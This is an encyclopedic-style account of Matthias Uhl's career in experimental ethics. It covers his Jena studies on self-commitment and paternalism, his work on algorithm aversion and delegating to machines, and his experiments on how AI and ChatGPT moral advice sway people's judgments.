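# Matthias Uhl: career and research in experimental ethics

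## Training in economics and the Jena doctorate, 1998 to 2011

Matthias Uhl is a German economist who heads the Chair of Economic and Social Ethics at the University of Hohenheim in Stuttgart. He works in experimental ethics, which uses controlled experiments on moral judgment and behaviour to inform ethical argument. In recent years he has mostly studied how people judge and behave when they deal with artificial intelligence.

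According to the curriculum vitae that the School of Governance at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) put online when he worked there, Uhl trained as an industrial clerk at the drug maker Boehringer Ingelheim from 1998 to 2000. He then earned two diplomas in Mainz, one in business administration at the University of Applied Sciences (2000 to 2004) and one in economics at the Johannes Gutenberg University (2004 to 2007). From 2008 he was a doctoral student in Jena, at the Max Planck Institute of Economics and the Friedrich Schiller University. He received his doctorate summa cum laude in 2011 for *Multiple Selves in Economics – Four Studies on Intrapersonal Conflict*.

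Uhl's English curriculum vitae lists three advisors: Werner Güth, an experimental economist best known for the ultimatum game; Hartmut Kliemt, a philosopher who works on the borders of economics; and Uwe Cantner, an economist of innovation at Jena. The German version, the TUM School of Governance's *PD Dr. Matthias Uhl*, lists the same three as *Gutachter* (thesis examiners). The dissertation is in the area that Güth and Kliemt share, the overlap between experimental economics and moral philosophy.

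### What experiments can tell about a moral question

All the Jena laboratory studies are incentivised experiments, which means that participants' choices determine real payments. The studies use real money because it is easier to say that you would punish a meddler than to give up ten cents to do it. The drawbacks are that the stakes are usually small, the situation is artificial, and the participants tend to be students who signed up for paid experiments.

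In a vignette experiment, participants judge a short description of a case whose details the researcher varies at random. Researchers can use this method to study situations that no laboratory could stage, such as a fatal accident. However, participants only give their opinions about a hypothetical case, and they may act differently in a real one.

Both kinds usually rely on random assignment. If chance decides who gets which version of a task, the groups should differ on average only in the version they got, so a difference in their answers too large to be chance must come from the version. Uhl ran into two problems with this method in Jena. The reasoning fails when people drop out for reasons connected with their version, and it doesn't help when participants choose their own groups.

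Economists rarely preregistered their studies during Uhl's doctorate. Preregistration means recording the design and planned analysis before collecting the data. It stops researchers from trying ten analyses and reporting only the one that worked, though it cannot fix a bad design.

These experimental tools can test the factual claims in a moral argument, but they cannot show what is right. Even if most people resent a rule, showing that it is wrong takes a further premise, such as that resentment is itself a harm or that the rule only works if people accept it. The University of Siegen, announcing Uhl's 2024 talk *Behavioral Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, described the approach as a departure from "armchair philosophy" that systematically considers the moral concepts and intuitions of laypeople. Philosophers still have to decide how much weight those intuitions deserve.

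### One person, several selves

A student resolves in the evening to get up at six, but at six would rather sleep. This is hard to explain with a model of a single decision-maker who has one fixed ranking of outcomes, so some economists model the person as several selves with conflicting aims, each in charge for a time. Heilmann (2010), in the London doctoral thesis *Rationality and time*, treats a rational decision-maker as a series of distinct but connected selves over time. Because the evening self acts first, it can put the alarm clock on the far side of the room. Economists call this self-commitment, which means removing one's own later options in order to keep to a plan.

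Uhl's experiment on this starts from an ambiguity in the evidence for an "intrapersonal empathy gap", the economist George Loewenstein's idea that people in a calm state fail to foresee what they will want when hungry, tired or craving, and vice versa. In one study that supports the idea, people who picked a snack for the next afternoon just after lunch often switched to something unhealthier when the experimenters came back and let them choose again. Uhl (2011), in *Challenging the Intrapersonal Empathy Gap*, pointed out that these people might have mispredicted their appetite, but they might also have known exactly what they would want and picked the healthy snack to stop themselves from having it, an attempt the experimenters undid by offering a second choice.

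So Uhl let participants partly commit themselves to a choice in advance. They logged in to two online sessions a week apart and came to the laboratory a week later to collect their money. They were randomly assigned to have the first session between 10.30 and 11.00 in the morning, when people are rested, and the second between 5.30 and 6.00, when they are not, or the other way round. In both sessions they chose how early to turn up for their pay, which fell from €16.90 for the slot at 6.00 to €8.10 for the slot at 8.45. A lottery determined which of the two choices counted. Before making the first choice, participants learned when the second session would take place and decided which of the two choices would have an 80% chance of counting.

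Participants who let their later self choose the odds, and then shifted in the predictable direction, had presumably not foreseen the shift. Uhl found such a shift among people who went from sleepy to rested, but no evidence of it among those who went from rested to sleepy. So when a commitment device was available, calm people did not appear naive about their coming weakness, which is the half of Loewenstein's claim that matters most for self-control. Uhl did not rely on comparing the two groups' choices because he expected more dropouts in the group that faced the early session first, mainly among people who hate getting up. Failing to find a gap among the participants who declined to commit also does not prove that there is none.

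### Being bound by someone else

Someone who would gladly put their own alarm clock out of reach might mind if a flatmate did it unasked. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin calls such interference weak paternalism when it only stops people from defeating their own goals, as a seatbelt law does for those who want to live long but are too lazy to buckle up. Strong paternalism corrects the goals themselves. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, has no reason to object to a commitment he would have chosen anyway, but someone who believes that interfering with others is wrong in principle may still object.

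In *Do Self-Committers Mind Commitment by Others?* (2010), Uhl tested this question in an experiment with 190 Jena students, and he published the study in a journal the next year as *Do Self-Committers Mind Other-Imposed Commitment?* (2011). Each student picked a time slot for the following morning, worth €17.50 at 6.00 and less with every later slot, down to €4. They then chose between liberty, which let them come later for the lower reward, and commitment, under which they earned nothing if they came later. Next they made the same choice for a partner, without knowing what the partner wanted. They could then raise or cut the partner's €5 by up to €2.50, paying ten cents for every fifty cents of change, and they decided this separately for a partner who had bound them and a partner who had left them free. After all these choices, the computer decided who was the "patron" and who the "protégé".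 The patron's earnings in this part depended only on the protégé's decision, so protégés could assume that the patron had been trying to please them.

Of the 188 students whom Uhl could classify, 55 bound themselves. On average the students changed their patron's pay as follows:

| Protégé's own choice | Patron imposed commitment | Patron left liberty |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment (55) | +€0.49 | +€0.64 |
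| Liberty (133) | −€0.06 | +€1.12 |

Students who bound themselves treated paternalists better than the other students did and rewarded liberal patrons less, which is the consequentialist pattern. But they still rewarded paternalists slightly less than liberals, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.37). Uhl's explanation is that two motives cancelled out, because these students liked the result of being bound but also held to a norm against interfering with other people. Their own conduct as patrons fits this, since 47% of them bound their partner, which is fewer than half but more than the 14% among students who had kept their liberty.

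The cancelling-out is the weakest part of the argument. The median reward in this group was zero for both kinds of patron, which would also happen if most of the 55 did not care. Some may not have had a clear wish to be bound. *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2021), a later experiment on gym attendance with 1,248 people, found that the take-up of commitment contracts partly reflected noise and mistaken beliefs. In *What Motivates Paternalism?*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020) found that people who restrict others do not remove the options they wish they could resist themselves, but act as if to bring others into line with their own aspirations. Both results can be true, since Uhl's patrons could only hold a partner to the partner's own plan, but the later one makes it harder to explain why self-committers were more willing to commit others.

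In the 2010 experiment, protégés judged the paternalist before they knew the outcome. In *Paternalism with hindsight*, Kataria, Levati and Uhl (2014) studied reactions once people knew whether the restriction had helped or hurt them. Protégés punished a paternalist who had restricted their choices if they ended up worse off. If they ended up better off, they did not punish on average and sometimes paid a reward. This held when the researchers controlled for whether protégés thought the paternalist meant well or ill. Kataria and colleagues conclude that people take a mainly consequentialist view of paternalism, and note that they studied how it is perceived, not whether it is justified. Rewarding people for actual outcomes is arguably a rather crude consequentialism, since many consequentialists would judge the paternalist by what could be expected at the time.

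### The absentminded driver

In the studies so far, plans fail because what people want changes. In 1997, the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein described a case where a plan still seems to fail even though the person wants the same thing and learns nothing new. A driver's route has two identical intersections. Taking the first exit is worth 0, taking the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. The driver cannot tell the intersections apart and, on reaching one, does not remember whether there was another before it.

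A driver who can only plan to "always exit" or "always drive on" should drive on, for a payoff of 1. But on reaching an intersection, the driver thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second. Exiting would yield 0 at the first and 4 at the second, an average of 2, so exiting looks better. Yet a driver who always reasons this way exits at the first intersection and gets 0.

Chance allows a better plan. Let *p* be the probability of driving on at each intersection. The driver takes the second exit with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and passes both with probability *p*², so the plan is worth

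4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

This is greatest at *p* = 2/3, where it comes to 4/3. Now put the driver on the road with that plan. Every trip reaches the first intersection and two in three reach the second, so the chance of being at the first is 0.6. Seen from there, a given *p* is worth

0.6(4*p* − 3*p*²) + 0.4(4 − 3*p*),

because at the second intersection exiting pays 4 and driving on pays 1. The maximum is now at *p* = 1/3, worth 1.8, against 1.6 for keeping to the plan. The driver wants to exit more often than planned.

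Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, denied that this is a paradox. The second calculation lets the driver change *p* at both intersections at once, although he can only decide at the one where he is. If *p* stays at 2/3 at the other intersection, the value of the present choice is 0.6 × 2*p* + 0.4(4 − 3*p*), which is 1.6 whatever *p* is, so he gains nothing by leaving the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, replied that the dispute depends on whether one reads the problem as having a planning stage, and as letting a decision-maker control, at one moment, what he does on later occasions.

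In *Imperfect recall and time inconsistencies*, Levati, Uhl and Zultan (2014) tested what people actually do. In 2009 they brought 144 students into the Jena laboratory and gave them so many decisions that they forgot earlier ones. Each student first planned for 56 road maps, built from 14 sets of payoffs in four colours, by filling an imaginary urn with 100 balls marked "exit" or "continue". The students then saw each map twice more, mixed with fillers, and made 144 further decisions. In half the sessions, the first appearance of a map stood for the first intersection. In the other half, the computer shuffled the order so that students could not rely on memory or a sense of time. Some students also had to guess which intersection they were at and bet on the guess.

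In all ten payoff sets that had the structure of the paradox, and in all four versions of the experiment, students drove on less often than they had planned; 35 of the 40 differences are significant at the 5% level. With payoffs of 0, 40 and 10, ten times those of the standard problem, students planned on average to continue with a probability of 74 to 80%, somewhat above the best plan of 67%. On the road, this probability fell to 44 and 53% in the two versions that relied on forgetting, but only to 69 and 76% in the two with shuffled order.

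Careless play cannot easily explain the gap. It should pull choices towards 50%, but students exited more often than planned even when they had planned to continue well under half the time. The gap was about half as large in the shuffled versions, which are the cleaner test. Across the ten payoff sets, students continued 85% as often as planned in those versions, against 69% in the others. Everyone planned first and drove second, so practice or tiredness could still account for some of the gap.

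The result is in the direction that Piccione and Rubinstein's analysis predicts. It does not show that they were right about the rational driver, since Aumann and his co-authors had made a claim about how one ought to reason, and students may reason badly. In the shuffled sessions, students could guess their position no better than by tossing a coin, yet those who guessed "second intersection" exited more often. Levati and colleagues suggest that people partly act as if they knew where they were, which neither theory includes.

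### The four studies

It is not certain which papers make up the dissertation, because Uhl's curriculum vitae gives their number but not their titles. By the spring of 2011 he had published four papers in Jena's working-paper series: the driver study, the experiments on weak paternalism and the empathy gap, and Migrow and Uhl's *The Resolution Game* (2009), on resolutions and self-binding. All four concern a person's earlier and later choices, so they are probably the four studies mentioned in the dissertation's title. The hindsight experiment is unlikely to be one of them, because Kataria and colleagues first circulated it in 2012, when Uhl was already in Munich.

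## Business ethics and the ethics of digitization at TUM, 2012 to about 2021

After Jena, Uhl moved into business ethics. According to the TUM School of Governance, he was a research associate at TUM's Peter Löscher Chair of Business Ethics from 2012 to 2017, and then led a junior research group called "Ethics of Digitization". The Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation (bidt) funded the group, according to bidt's *ChatGPT and the influence on moral judgement*. Christoph Lütge, who has a background in philosophy and business informatics, holds the Peter Löscher Chair.

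The German version of Uhl's curriculum vitae lists him as PD (*Privatdozent*), which implies a habilitation, the traditional German qualification for a professorship, but gives no date or place for it. According to an author note on the Portobello Bookshop's page for *Business Ethics and Digitization*, a book to which he and Lütge contributed, he obtained it in philosophy at TUM in 2019. His doctorate was in economics, and he had been using economic methods to test philosophical questions.

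TUM (2019) announced the opening of its Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (IEAI) that October, with Lütge as director. Uhl's curriculum vitae lists no post there, but IEAI's *Online-Offline Spillovers* (2024) names him and Jürgen Pfeffer as principal investigators of a project on whether attention on social media polarises people's political opinions and weakens their commitment to truth. They planned to vary the attention in online field experiments and then observe the same people in a laboratory. When Gari Walkowitz joined the project, IEAI's *New Researcher* described him as a member of Uhl's team at TUM.

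### Order ethics and the case for experiments

Lütge works on order ethics. This approach holds that a competitive society has to secure morality mainly through rules and incentives, because appeals to individual conscience are too weak. "Order" means the framework of rules within which people and firms act.

Suppose two firms share a river that both need clean. If both filter their waste, each earns 5, and if neither does, each earns 2. If only one filters, it earns 0, because it bears the cost and is undercut by its rival, which earns 8. Each firm earns more by dumping whatever the other does, so both dump and earn 2. A manager who filters because he was told to be good risks earning 0. A fine of 4 for dumping works better. A firm then earns 5 by filtering and 4 by dumping if the other filters, and 0 by filtering and −2 by dumping if the other dumps, so both filter.

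Fines still need people to support them. Jan Gogoll and Uhl studied this problem in *Leviathan for sale*, a 2020 paper listed in bidt's *Prof. Dr. Matthias Uhl*. They found that people undervalue institutions that enforce cooperation, and the paper's subtitle calls it a fallacy to trust in people instead of institutions. With Lütge and Johanna Jauernig, Uhl also studied voluntary agreements between competitors and whom people punish after a competition.

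Order ethics particularly needs experiments, because a rule that looks right on paper may fail if people evade it or respond to it unexpectedly. In 2014 Lütge, Hannes Rusch and Uhl edited *Experimental Ethics: Toward an Empirical Moral Philosophy*. The volume also covered the objection that experimental findings cannot show what is right. The PhilPeople abstract of one chapter, *Intuitions, Experiments, and Armchairs*, begins with ethicists who would give no weight to low-level intuitions about cases.

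Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) later answered the objection in *Hiding Behind Machines*. They accept that moral arguments rest on reasons and that a description of behaviour cannot replace them, but point out that philosophers use facts all the time. Kant's principle that "ought implies can" makes a duty depend on what people are able to do. John Rawls tested principles of justice against his own considered judgments, a method that Uhl's teachers Güth and Kliemt call "armchair empiricism". They add that Rawls's difference principle, which allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst off, assumes that people on average dislike risk, an assumption that experiments can test.

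The Rawls example is questionable, because Rawls did not want the principles to depend on anyone's attitude to risk. The general reply is sound, but it shows only that ethicists need facts about abilities and consequences, not how much weight intuitions deserve. In a talk to doctoral students, Uhl made a similarly modest case for experiments. According to WCGE's *Responsibility and Retribution, or Why We Mistrust Algorithms*, he warned that an ethics of digitization without evidence might build on false assumptions about people's intuitions.

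### Lying in front of others

In *Spot on for liars! How public scrutiny influences ethical behavior*, Ostermaier and Uhl (2017) tested the belief that people act better when others are watching. This belief underlies a popular rule of thumb that people should do only what they would be happy to see reported in a newspaper.

They brought 130 students into TUM's laboratory in groups of 13. Each student rolled a die in a closed booth and typed in the result, which was worth €2 per point. Nobody could check individual reports, but honest reports should average about 3.5, so the researchers could detect lying across the group. Half the students also had to stand up, face the others and announce the number they had entered. Before rolling, every student guessed the average that the other twelve would report, for up to €12. A coin toss decided whether the guess or the report determined the payment.

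Afterwards the students said whether it is permissible to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five (the trolley problem). Ostermaier and Uhl classed the 78 who said yes as outcome-minded and the 52 who said no as rule-minded.

Reports averaged 4.91 in private and 4.38 in public (p = 0.027), so students lied in both conditions but less in front of the group. Only the outcome-minded students reacted to the audience, averaging 5.13 in private and 4.21 in public, while the rule-minded averaged 4.58 and 4.65. Students expected others to report about 4.2 in either condition, less than they actually did. In public, the outcome-minded reported almost exactly what they expected from others, but in private they reported nearly a full point more. Ostermaier and Uhl conclude that an audience makes such people conform to what they believe is normal, and that it raised honesty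 here because they overestimated how honest others were. Where people expect others to lie a lot, an audience could make them less honest.

One answer to a trolley problem is a weak measure of someone's moral outlook. The rule-minded students lied about as much overall as the others (4.62 against 4.67), which is surprising if they were committed to rules. The students also answered the trolley problem after the dice game, so the game could have influenced their answers, although the split was 39 to 26 in both conditions. The effect of the audience on the average report is the safer finding because it does not depend on this classification.

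### Aversion to machines

In 2017 Uhl began to study algorithms in his experiments. TUM's *Current research projects at the chair* listed two aims for his group: to work out how people and machines should interact when decisions have moral consequences, and to study resistance to digitization, which TUM said was often due to prejudice against computers in new areas.

The resistance is a case of algorithm aversion, the tendency to give a machine's decision or advice less weight than the same decision or advice from a person. In *Rage against the machine*, Gogoll and Uhl (2018) had participants decide whether to delegate a calculation task to a machine when the result had monetary consequences for a third party. Impartial observers then evaluated the decision. Participants were reluctant to use the machine, and observers were rather critical of those who did. Neither doubts about the machine's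 usefulness nor a lack of trust in it explained the pattern, and a survey after the experiment did not support other explanations either. Gogoll and Uhl wrote that they "may thus observe an aversion per se" to machines in the moral domain.

That conclusion rests on ruling out other explanations, so an untested one could still overturn it. Uhl offered one in his talk to the doctoral students. According to WCGE, he hypothesized that people dislike algorithms because handing responsibility to a machine leaves nobody to punish.

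Jauernig, Uhl and Walkowitz tested another explanation in two laboratory experiments in early 2020. They suspected that people value a human decision-maker's freedom to set a rule aside when a case seems to call for it. bidt lists their paper, *People Prefer Moral Discretion to Algorithms* (2022), as work of Uhl's group.

Each experiment had 90 students, about two-thirds of them "workers" and the rest "deciders". Workers spent eight minutes moving sliders on a screen to the exact middle and earned ten cents for each one they got right. The computer paired them, doubled the earnings of one randomly chosen worker in each pair and put both workers' earnings into a joint budget. If one worker placed 20 sliders and was lucky, and the other placed five, they had €4.50 to share. People could honestly disagree about how to divide the money, because it came partly from effort and partly from luck.

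Before the work began, each decider had picked one of six rules for sharing, such as equal shares or payment by merit, and the computer had randomly drawn one of these picks. Workers did not know which rule it was. They could pay ten cents to choose whether a human decider or an algorithm would apply it, or pay nothing and leave that undecided. The algorithm always applied the drawn rule. In the first experiment, the human decider could look at the pair's results and switch to another rule for free. In the second, a decider who switched lost the whole €10 fee, and so had almost no real discretion.

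| Workers' choice | Human free to change the rule (60 workers) | Human who pays to change the rule (58 workers) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 55% | 14% |
| Algorithm | 18% | 19% |
| No preference | 27% | 67% |

The preference for a human disappeared once changing the rule became expensive. The three researchers conclude that people object to the machine's lack of discretion, not to the machine itself. The result also counts against Uhl's earlier hypothesis that workers want somebody to blame, since such workers should have preferred a human in the second experiment too. It does not refute the hypothesis, because a person who can hardly depart from a rule is hard to blame.

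No algorithm in the design can depart from the rule, so the results cannot show whether participants wanted discretion in general or human discretion in particular. The participants came from a technical university and may have been unusually comfortable with computers. The second experiment had only 58 workers, too few to rule out a modest preference for humans.

Only four of the 20 deciders who could change the rule for free did so, as did one of the 15 for whom it was expensive. All five went back to the rule they had originally proposed, so they seem to have used their discretion to impose the rule they preferred, not to show mercy in a particular case. Workers may have hoped for more leniency from a human. In the first experiment, those with a human decider had placed 19 sliders on average, against 28 for those under the algorithm. Since most workers had chosen their regime, it is unclear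 from these figures whether weaker workers sought out the human or whether the prospect of leniency made people work less.

### Responsibility and punishment

Whether people want a machine to decide is a separate question from whom they hold responsible when it decides badly. The philosopher John Danaher describes a "retribution gap" that arises because people who suffer harm look for someone to punish, but a robot is not a suitable target. As an example of where the anger may go, Feier and colleagues cite attacks in Arizona on self-driving cars and their uninvolved passengers after one such car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018.

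Feier and colleagues asked whether a person can escape punishment by delegating to a machine. In the first half of 2019, 149 students each had up to five minutes to solve ten visual puzzles. They then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would count. The computer drew one answer at random, and if it was correct, another participant received extra money. Each student was randomly assigned a possible delegate, either another participant or an algorithm programmed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. Students saw the delegate's error record before choosing, so they had no reason to think the machine better or worse than a person.

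The people whose money was at stake could then add up to €4 to the other student's pay or take up to €4 away. They set an amount for each possible combination of choice and outcome before they learned which one had occurred. On average they gave the following:

| Available delegate and outcome | Student used own work | Student delegated | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, success | €2.03 | €2.09 | 0.720 |
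| Human, failure | €0.73 | €0.83 | 0.559 |
| Machine, success | €2.38 | €2.70 | 0.106 |
| Machine, failure | €0.85 | €1.30 | 0.041 |

Feier and colleagues conclude that delegating to a machine protects people from punishment for a bad outcome, but delegating to a person does not. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. All the averages are rewards, so "punishment" here means a smaller reward. More importantly, the conclusion is about the difference between machine and human delegates, but the p-values only compare delegating with doing the work oneself. After a failure, people who had delegated to a machine received an average of 44 cents more than those who had done the work themselves, and people who had delegated to a human received 10 cents more. The reported means and p-values imply a p-value of about 0.2 for the difference between these gains, so it could easily be chance. People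 who had delegated to a machine also received 32 cents more after a success, which suggests that any leniency may not be specific to failure. Feier and colleagues call the study explorative and want others to replicate it.

The students did not clearly use the machine as a shield. Of those who could delegate to a machine, 56% did, compared with 46% of those who could delegate to a human, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.28). The students who delegated were mainly those who thought they had made many mistakes. This experiment found no algorithm aversion, unlike the one Gogoll and Uhl had published four years earlier. The two studies used different tasks, and impartial observers evaluated delegation in the earlier study, whereas the people affected by it did so in the later one.

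In a larger, more recent study, *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) gave participants a real choice between donating a mosquito net for one child and vitamin A supplements for seven. Across two experiments with 5,639 people, participants delegated the decision significantly more often when the delegate was an AI than when it was another person. They also rated the AI's moral abilities more highly when they had the option of delegating to it, which Hüholt and Szech read as a way of justifying the transfer of responsibility. These results need not contradict the preference for human discretion that Jauernig, Uhl and Walkowitz found, because their workers were choosing who would decide about their own pay, while the donors faced a hard choice for others that they could avoid by delegating.

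Later evidence on punishment is less favourable to Uhl's conclusion. *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior* (2025) found that people punished selfish decision-makers equally whether the advice had come from an AI or a human, and held those who followed the AI more responsible. However, taking advice differs from delegating because the person still makes the final decision.

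Feier and colleagues had worried that people would be tempted to misuse machines if doing so made it easy to avoid punishment. Drawing on order ethics, they proposed that institutions hold companies and individuals liable for the harm their algorithms cause, because the public may be too lenient. Experiments described in the Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty* have since supported the worry about misuse. People cheated more when they delegated a task to a machine, and cheating was most common, at over 80%, when people could give the machine a general goal instead of explicit rules.

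## The Ingolstadt professorship and the experiments on AI moral advice, about 2021 to 2024

Uhl's next post was at Technische Hochschule Ingolstadt (THI), a university of applied sciences in Bavaria. THI announced him as one of twelve professors who started together, and *The Faculty of Engineering and Management welcomes its five new professors*, also from THI, dates that intake to the summer semester of 2021. By June of that year, the preprint of *Zombies in the Loop?* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2021) listed THI as his affiliation.

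His professorship, in the Faculty of Computer Science, covered the social implications and ethical aspects of AI and was one of a group of posts on AI in transport. According to Technische Hochschule Ingolstadt's *Professorships in the AI Mobility Node Ingolstadt*, AI needs social acceptance, and the holder was to work out how AI in mobility could gain it. This job description reflected a worry that people would reject AI, but Uhl's main experiments in Ingolstadt suggested that people follow AI even when they have reason to distrust it.

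In the 2024 talk that the University of Siegen announced, Uhl divided his field into machine ethics and human-machine ethics. Machine ethics, as he used the term, includes algorithm aversion and laypeople's views on the use of AI. Most of the Ingolstadt experiments belong to human-machine ethics, which concerns how using AI changes people's own moral behaviour.

Uhl wrote the three main papers of this period with Sebastian Krügel and Andreas Ostermaier. Krügel, an economist, was affiliated with both THI and TUM in 2021 and worked as a research associate at Uhl's Ingolstadt chair. He is now a postdoctoral researcher at Uhl's chair in Hohenheim. According to the University of Hohenheim's *Current affairs*, he completed his habilitation in economics at the University of Giessen on 11 February 2026.

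Ostermaier is an accounting researcher. He and Uhl had run the dice experiment on lying in public. Duncker & Humblot's *Andreas Ostermaier* lists degrees from Passau, Strasbourg and Munich, and a doctorate in business administration from Munich. He worked at TUM from 2012 to 2018 and then moved to the University of Southern Denmark, where he became an associate professor in 2019, according to Coursalytics' *Andreas Ostermaier*. In August 2024, Zeppelin University in Friedrichshafen appointed him to its chair of sustainability accounting and controlling (Zeppelin University, 2024).

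### Advice on whether to favour a friend

An AI moral advisor is an algorithm or chatbot that advises a person on a moral decision. Official guidelines commonly say that AI must be trustworthy, partly because people will otherwise refuse to use it. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2022) tested this claim about refusal in three preregistered vignette experiments, reported in *Zombies in the Loop?*. They recruited 2,017 US residents online in March 2021 and analysed responses from the 1,593 who answered a comprehension question correctly.

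Each participant imagined having to choose between friendship and duty. In one version, a recruiter has shortlisted a friend and a stranger, and finds the stranger more suitable but feels obliged to the friend. In the others, a prosecutor decides whose firm to raid, and a health official decides who gets the next place on a list for donated kidneys. An advisor then called favouring the friend either acceptable or unacceptable, chosen at random. Participants read that nobody would ever learn whether the decision-maker had followed the advice. They marked their leaning on a scale from 0 (friend) to 100 (stranger), and the researchers counted anything below 50 as a choice for the friend.

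Each experiment used a different kind of advisor. The first used either an impartial person or an algorithm that imitated impartial people. The second used an algorithm, and participants learned that nobody knew what its advice was based on. The third used either a convicted criminal or an algorithm that imitated convicted criminals. If participants had ignored an advisor, they would have chosen the friend equally often whatever the advice.

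| Advisor | Chose friend when advisor called it unacceptable | Chose friend when advisor called it acceptable | Shift towards friend on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial person | 23% | 43% | 16.0 points |
| Algorithm imitating impartial people | 20% | 34% | 12.8 points |
| Algorithm with unknown basis | 21% | 32% | 11.0 points |
| Convicted criminal | 28% | 27% | 1.6 points |
| Algorithm imitating convicted criminals | 15% | 36% | 17.5 points |

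Only the criminal's advice had no significant effect on the scale. Krügel and colleagues conclude that people trust AI too much, because participants followed an opaque algorithm and even one with a suspicious source. They suggest that motivated reasoning may explain why participants followed the opaque algorithm. The choice between friend and stranger is unpleasant, and advice relieves people of it, so they may assume that the algorithm is sound.

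The most striking result is the contrast between the criminal and the algorithm that imitated him. Krügel and colleagues tested this contrast directly instead of only comparing each effect with zero, and found that the algorithm moved people 15.9 points more than the criminal did (p < 0.01). But they ran all the sessions with the algorithm first and those with the criminal afterwards, so participants were not randomly assigned to an advisor. About 63% of the people with the human advisor were men, compared with 40% of those with the algorithm. When the researchers controlled for sex, age and several attitudes, the difference in influence was still 14.2 points. It is therefore probably real, but the evidence is weaker than a fully randomised comparison would give.

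Even if the difference is real, people may not be careless. They may think an algorithm that imitates many convicts is more reliable than one convict, or assume that nobody would offer such a tool unless it worked. Krügel and colleagues concede that criminals may know what is right and fail to do it, in which case their advice could be good.

The experiments also don't show that people and algorithms have equal influence. In the first experiment, which did assign the advisor at random, the algorithm had 3.4 points less influence than the person, with a standard error of 5.1. The algorithm's influence could have been anywhere from about 7 points more than the person's to about 13 points less, which is a wide range given that the whole effect of the person's advice was only 16 points.

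Afterwards, 21 to 26% of participants said they would have judged differently without the advice, while 51 to 60% said most other participants would have. Krügel and colleagues take this as a sign that people underestimate how susceptible they are. However, switching an algorithm's advice from one side to the other changed 11 to 21 of every 100 choices, so 21 to 26% is not obviously too low. The participants may have misjudged others more than themselves.

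### Who should correct whom

AI advice leaves the final decision to a person. Many guidelines call for such a "human in the loop" as a safeguard, meaning someone who reviews or makes the final decision. In *Algorithms as partners in crime*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) studied whether people correct bad decisions by machines, and compared this with the reverse arrangement, in which the machine corrects the person.

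They used a power-to-take game, in which one player decides how much to take from another. Ostermaier, Uhl and Krügel (2023), in *AI-Powered Moral Advisors*, a set of seminar slides, present it with 10 units. Without a corrector, player B requests an amount *x* and receives it, and player A is left with 10 − *x*. A corrector names a second amount, *y*, and B then gets only the smaller of the two:

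B receives min(*x*, *y*), and A keeps 10 − min(*x*, *y*).

If B requests 8 and the corrector names 5, B gets 5 and A keeps 5. If the corrector names 9 instead, that number has no effect, so B gets 8 and A keeps 2.

In the first arrangement, B made the request without knowing what the corrector would name. The corrector was an algorithm for some players and a third person for others. B's requests were similar in both cases, and B did not ask for less when facing possible correction by an algorithm than in a game without correction.

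In the second arrangement, the algorithm chose an amount first and B could correct it. If the algorithm chose 9, for example, a B who thought 6 was fair could request 6 and leave A with 4. But when players knew that the algorithm would not restrain them, they requested more than players who decided without an algorithm. Krügel and colleagues conclude that people exploited the machine's bad decisions, and they favour a process in which the human decides and the machine corrects.

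The game is a hard test of human oversight because B earns money by not correcting the machine. A judge or doctor who reviews an algorithm's recommendation usually doesn't profit from its errors, though a manager whose bonus depends on them might. B may also have read the algorithm's high figure as a hint about what is normal, and Ostermaier and Uhl's dice game had already suggested that such beliefs matter. Under the proposed remedy, a machine protects A only if somebody has set its limit well. The prospect of correction did not make people more modest, so any protection has to come from the limit itself, and a limit of 9 stops almost nothing.

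### ChatGPT and the trolley

In both of these studies the machine gave its verdict without reasons. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, released on 30 November 2022, could also argue for its advice. Two weeks later, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, using several wordings and a new conversation each time. Sometimes it argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They used three of the answers on each side in a preregistered online experiment on 21 December, which they reported in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023).

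Participants judged one of two versions of the trolley problem. In the switch dilemma, which the dice study also used, diverting the trolley kills one person instead of five. In the bridge dilemma, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. One person would again die instead of five, so a utilitarian, who compares total harm, will tend to accept the sacrifice in both. Kantians object to the push because it uses a person as a mere means. Most people would hit the switch but not push the stranger.

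Before judging, each participant read a transcript with one of the six answers. The 24 conditions came from crossing four things:

- the switch or the bridge dilemma
- advice for or against the sacrifice
- a label that attributed the advice to ChatGPT or to an unspecified "moral advisor"
- one of three versions of the text.

The advice influenced judgments in both dilemmas and under both labels (p < 0.001 in each case). In the bridge dilemma, where most people usually reject the sacrifice, it changed the majority view. Krügel and colleagues report that the effect was almost the same whether or not participants knew that a chatbot had written the advice. The switch dilemma data fit this well (p = 0.62). In the bridge dilemma, the effect was weaker under the ChatGPT label and the difference only just missed significance (p = 0.054), so disclosure may have reduced the advice's influence somewhat.

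Of the participants, 80% said they would have made the same judgment without advice. Many of them may have been right, so this figure alone is weak evidence that they misjudged the advice's influence. But if participants had correctly subtracted that influence, the judgments they all said they would have made without advice should not depend on which advice they had read. They did, in both dilemmas and under both labels (p < 0.01). Only 67% thought that the other participants would have judged the same without advice, and 79% considered themselves more ethical than the others.

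Krügel and colleagues wrote that ChatGPT "corrupts rather than improves" its users' moral judgment. Their experiment gives reason for concern because it shows that arbitrary advice can influence people. But philosophers disagree about the right answer to these dilemmas, so the experiment does not show that the advice made people's judgment worse. It also had no group without advice, so it is unclear how much either recommendation changed what people would otherwise have thought.

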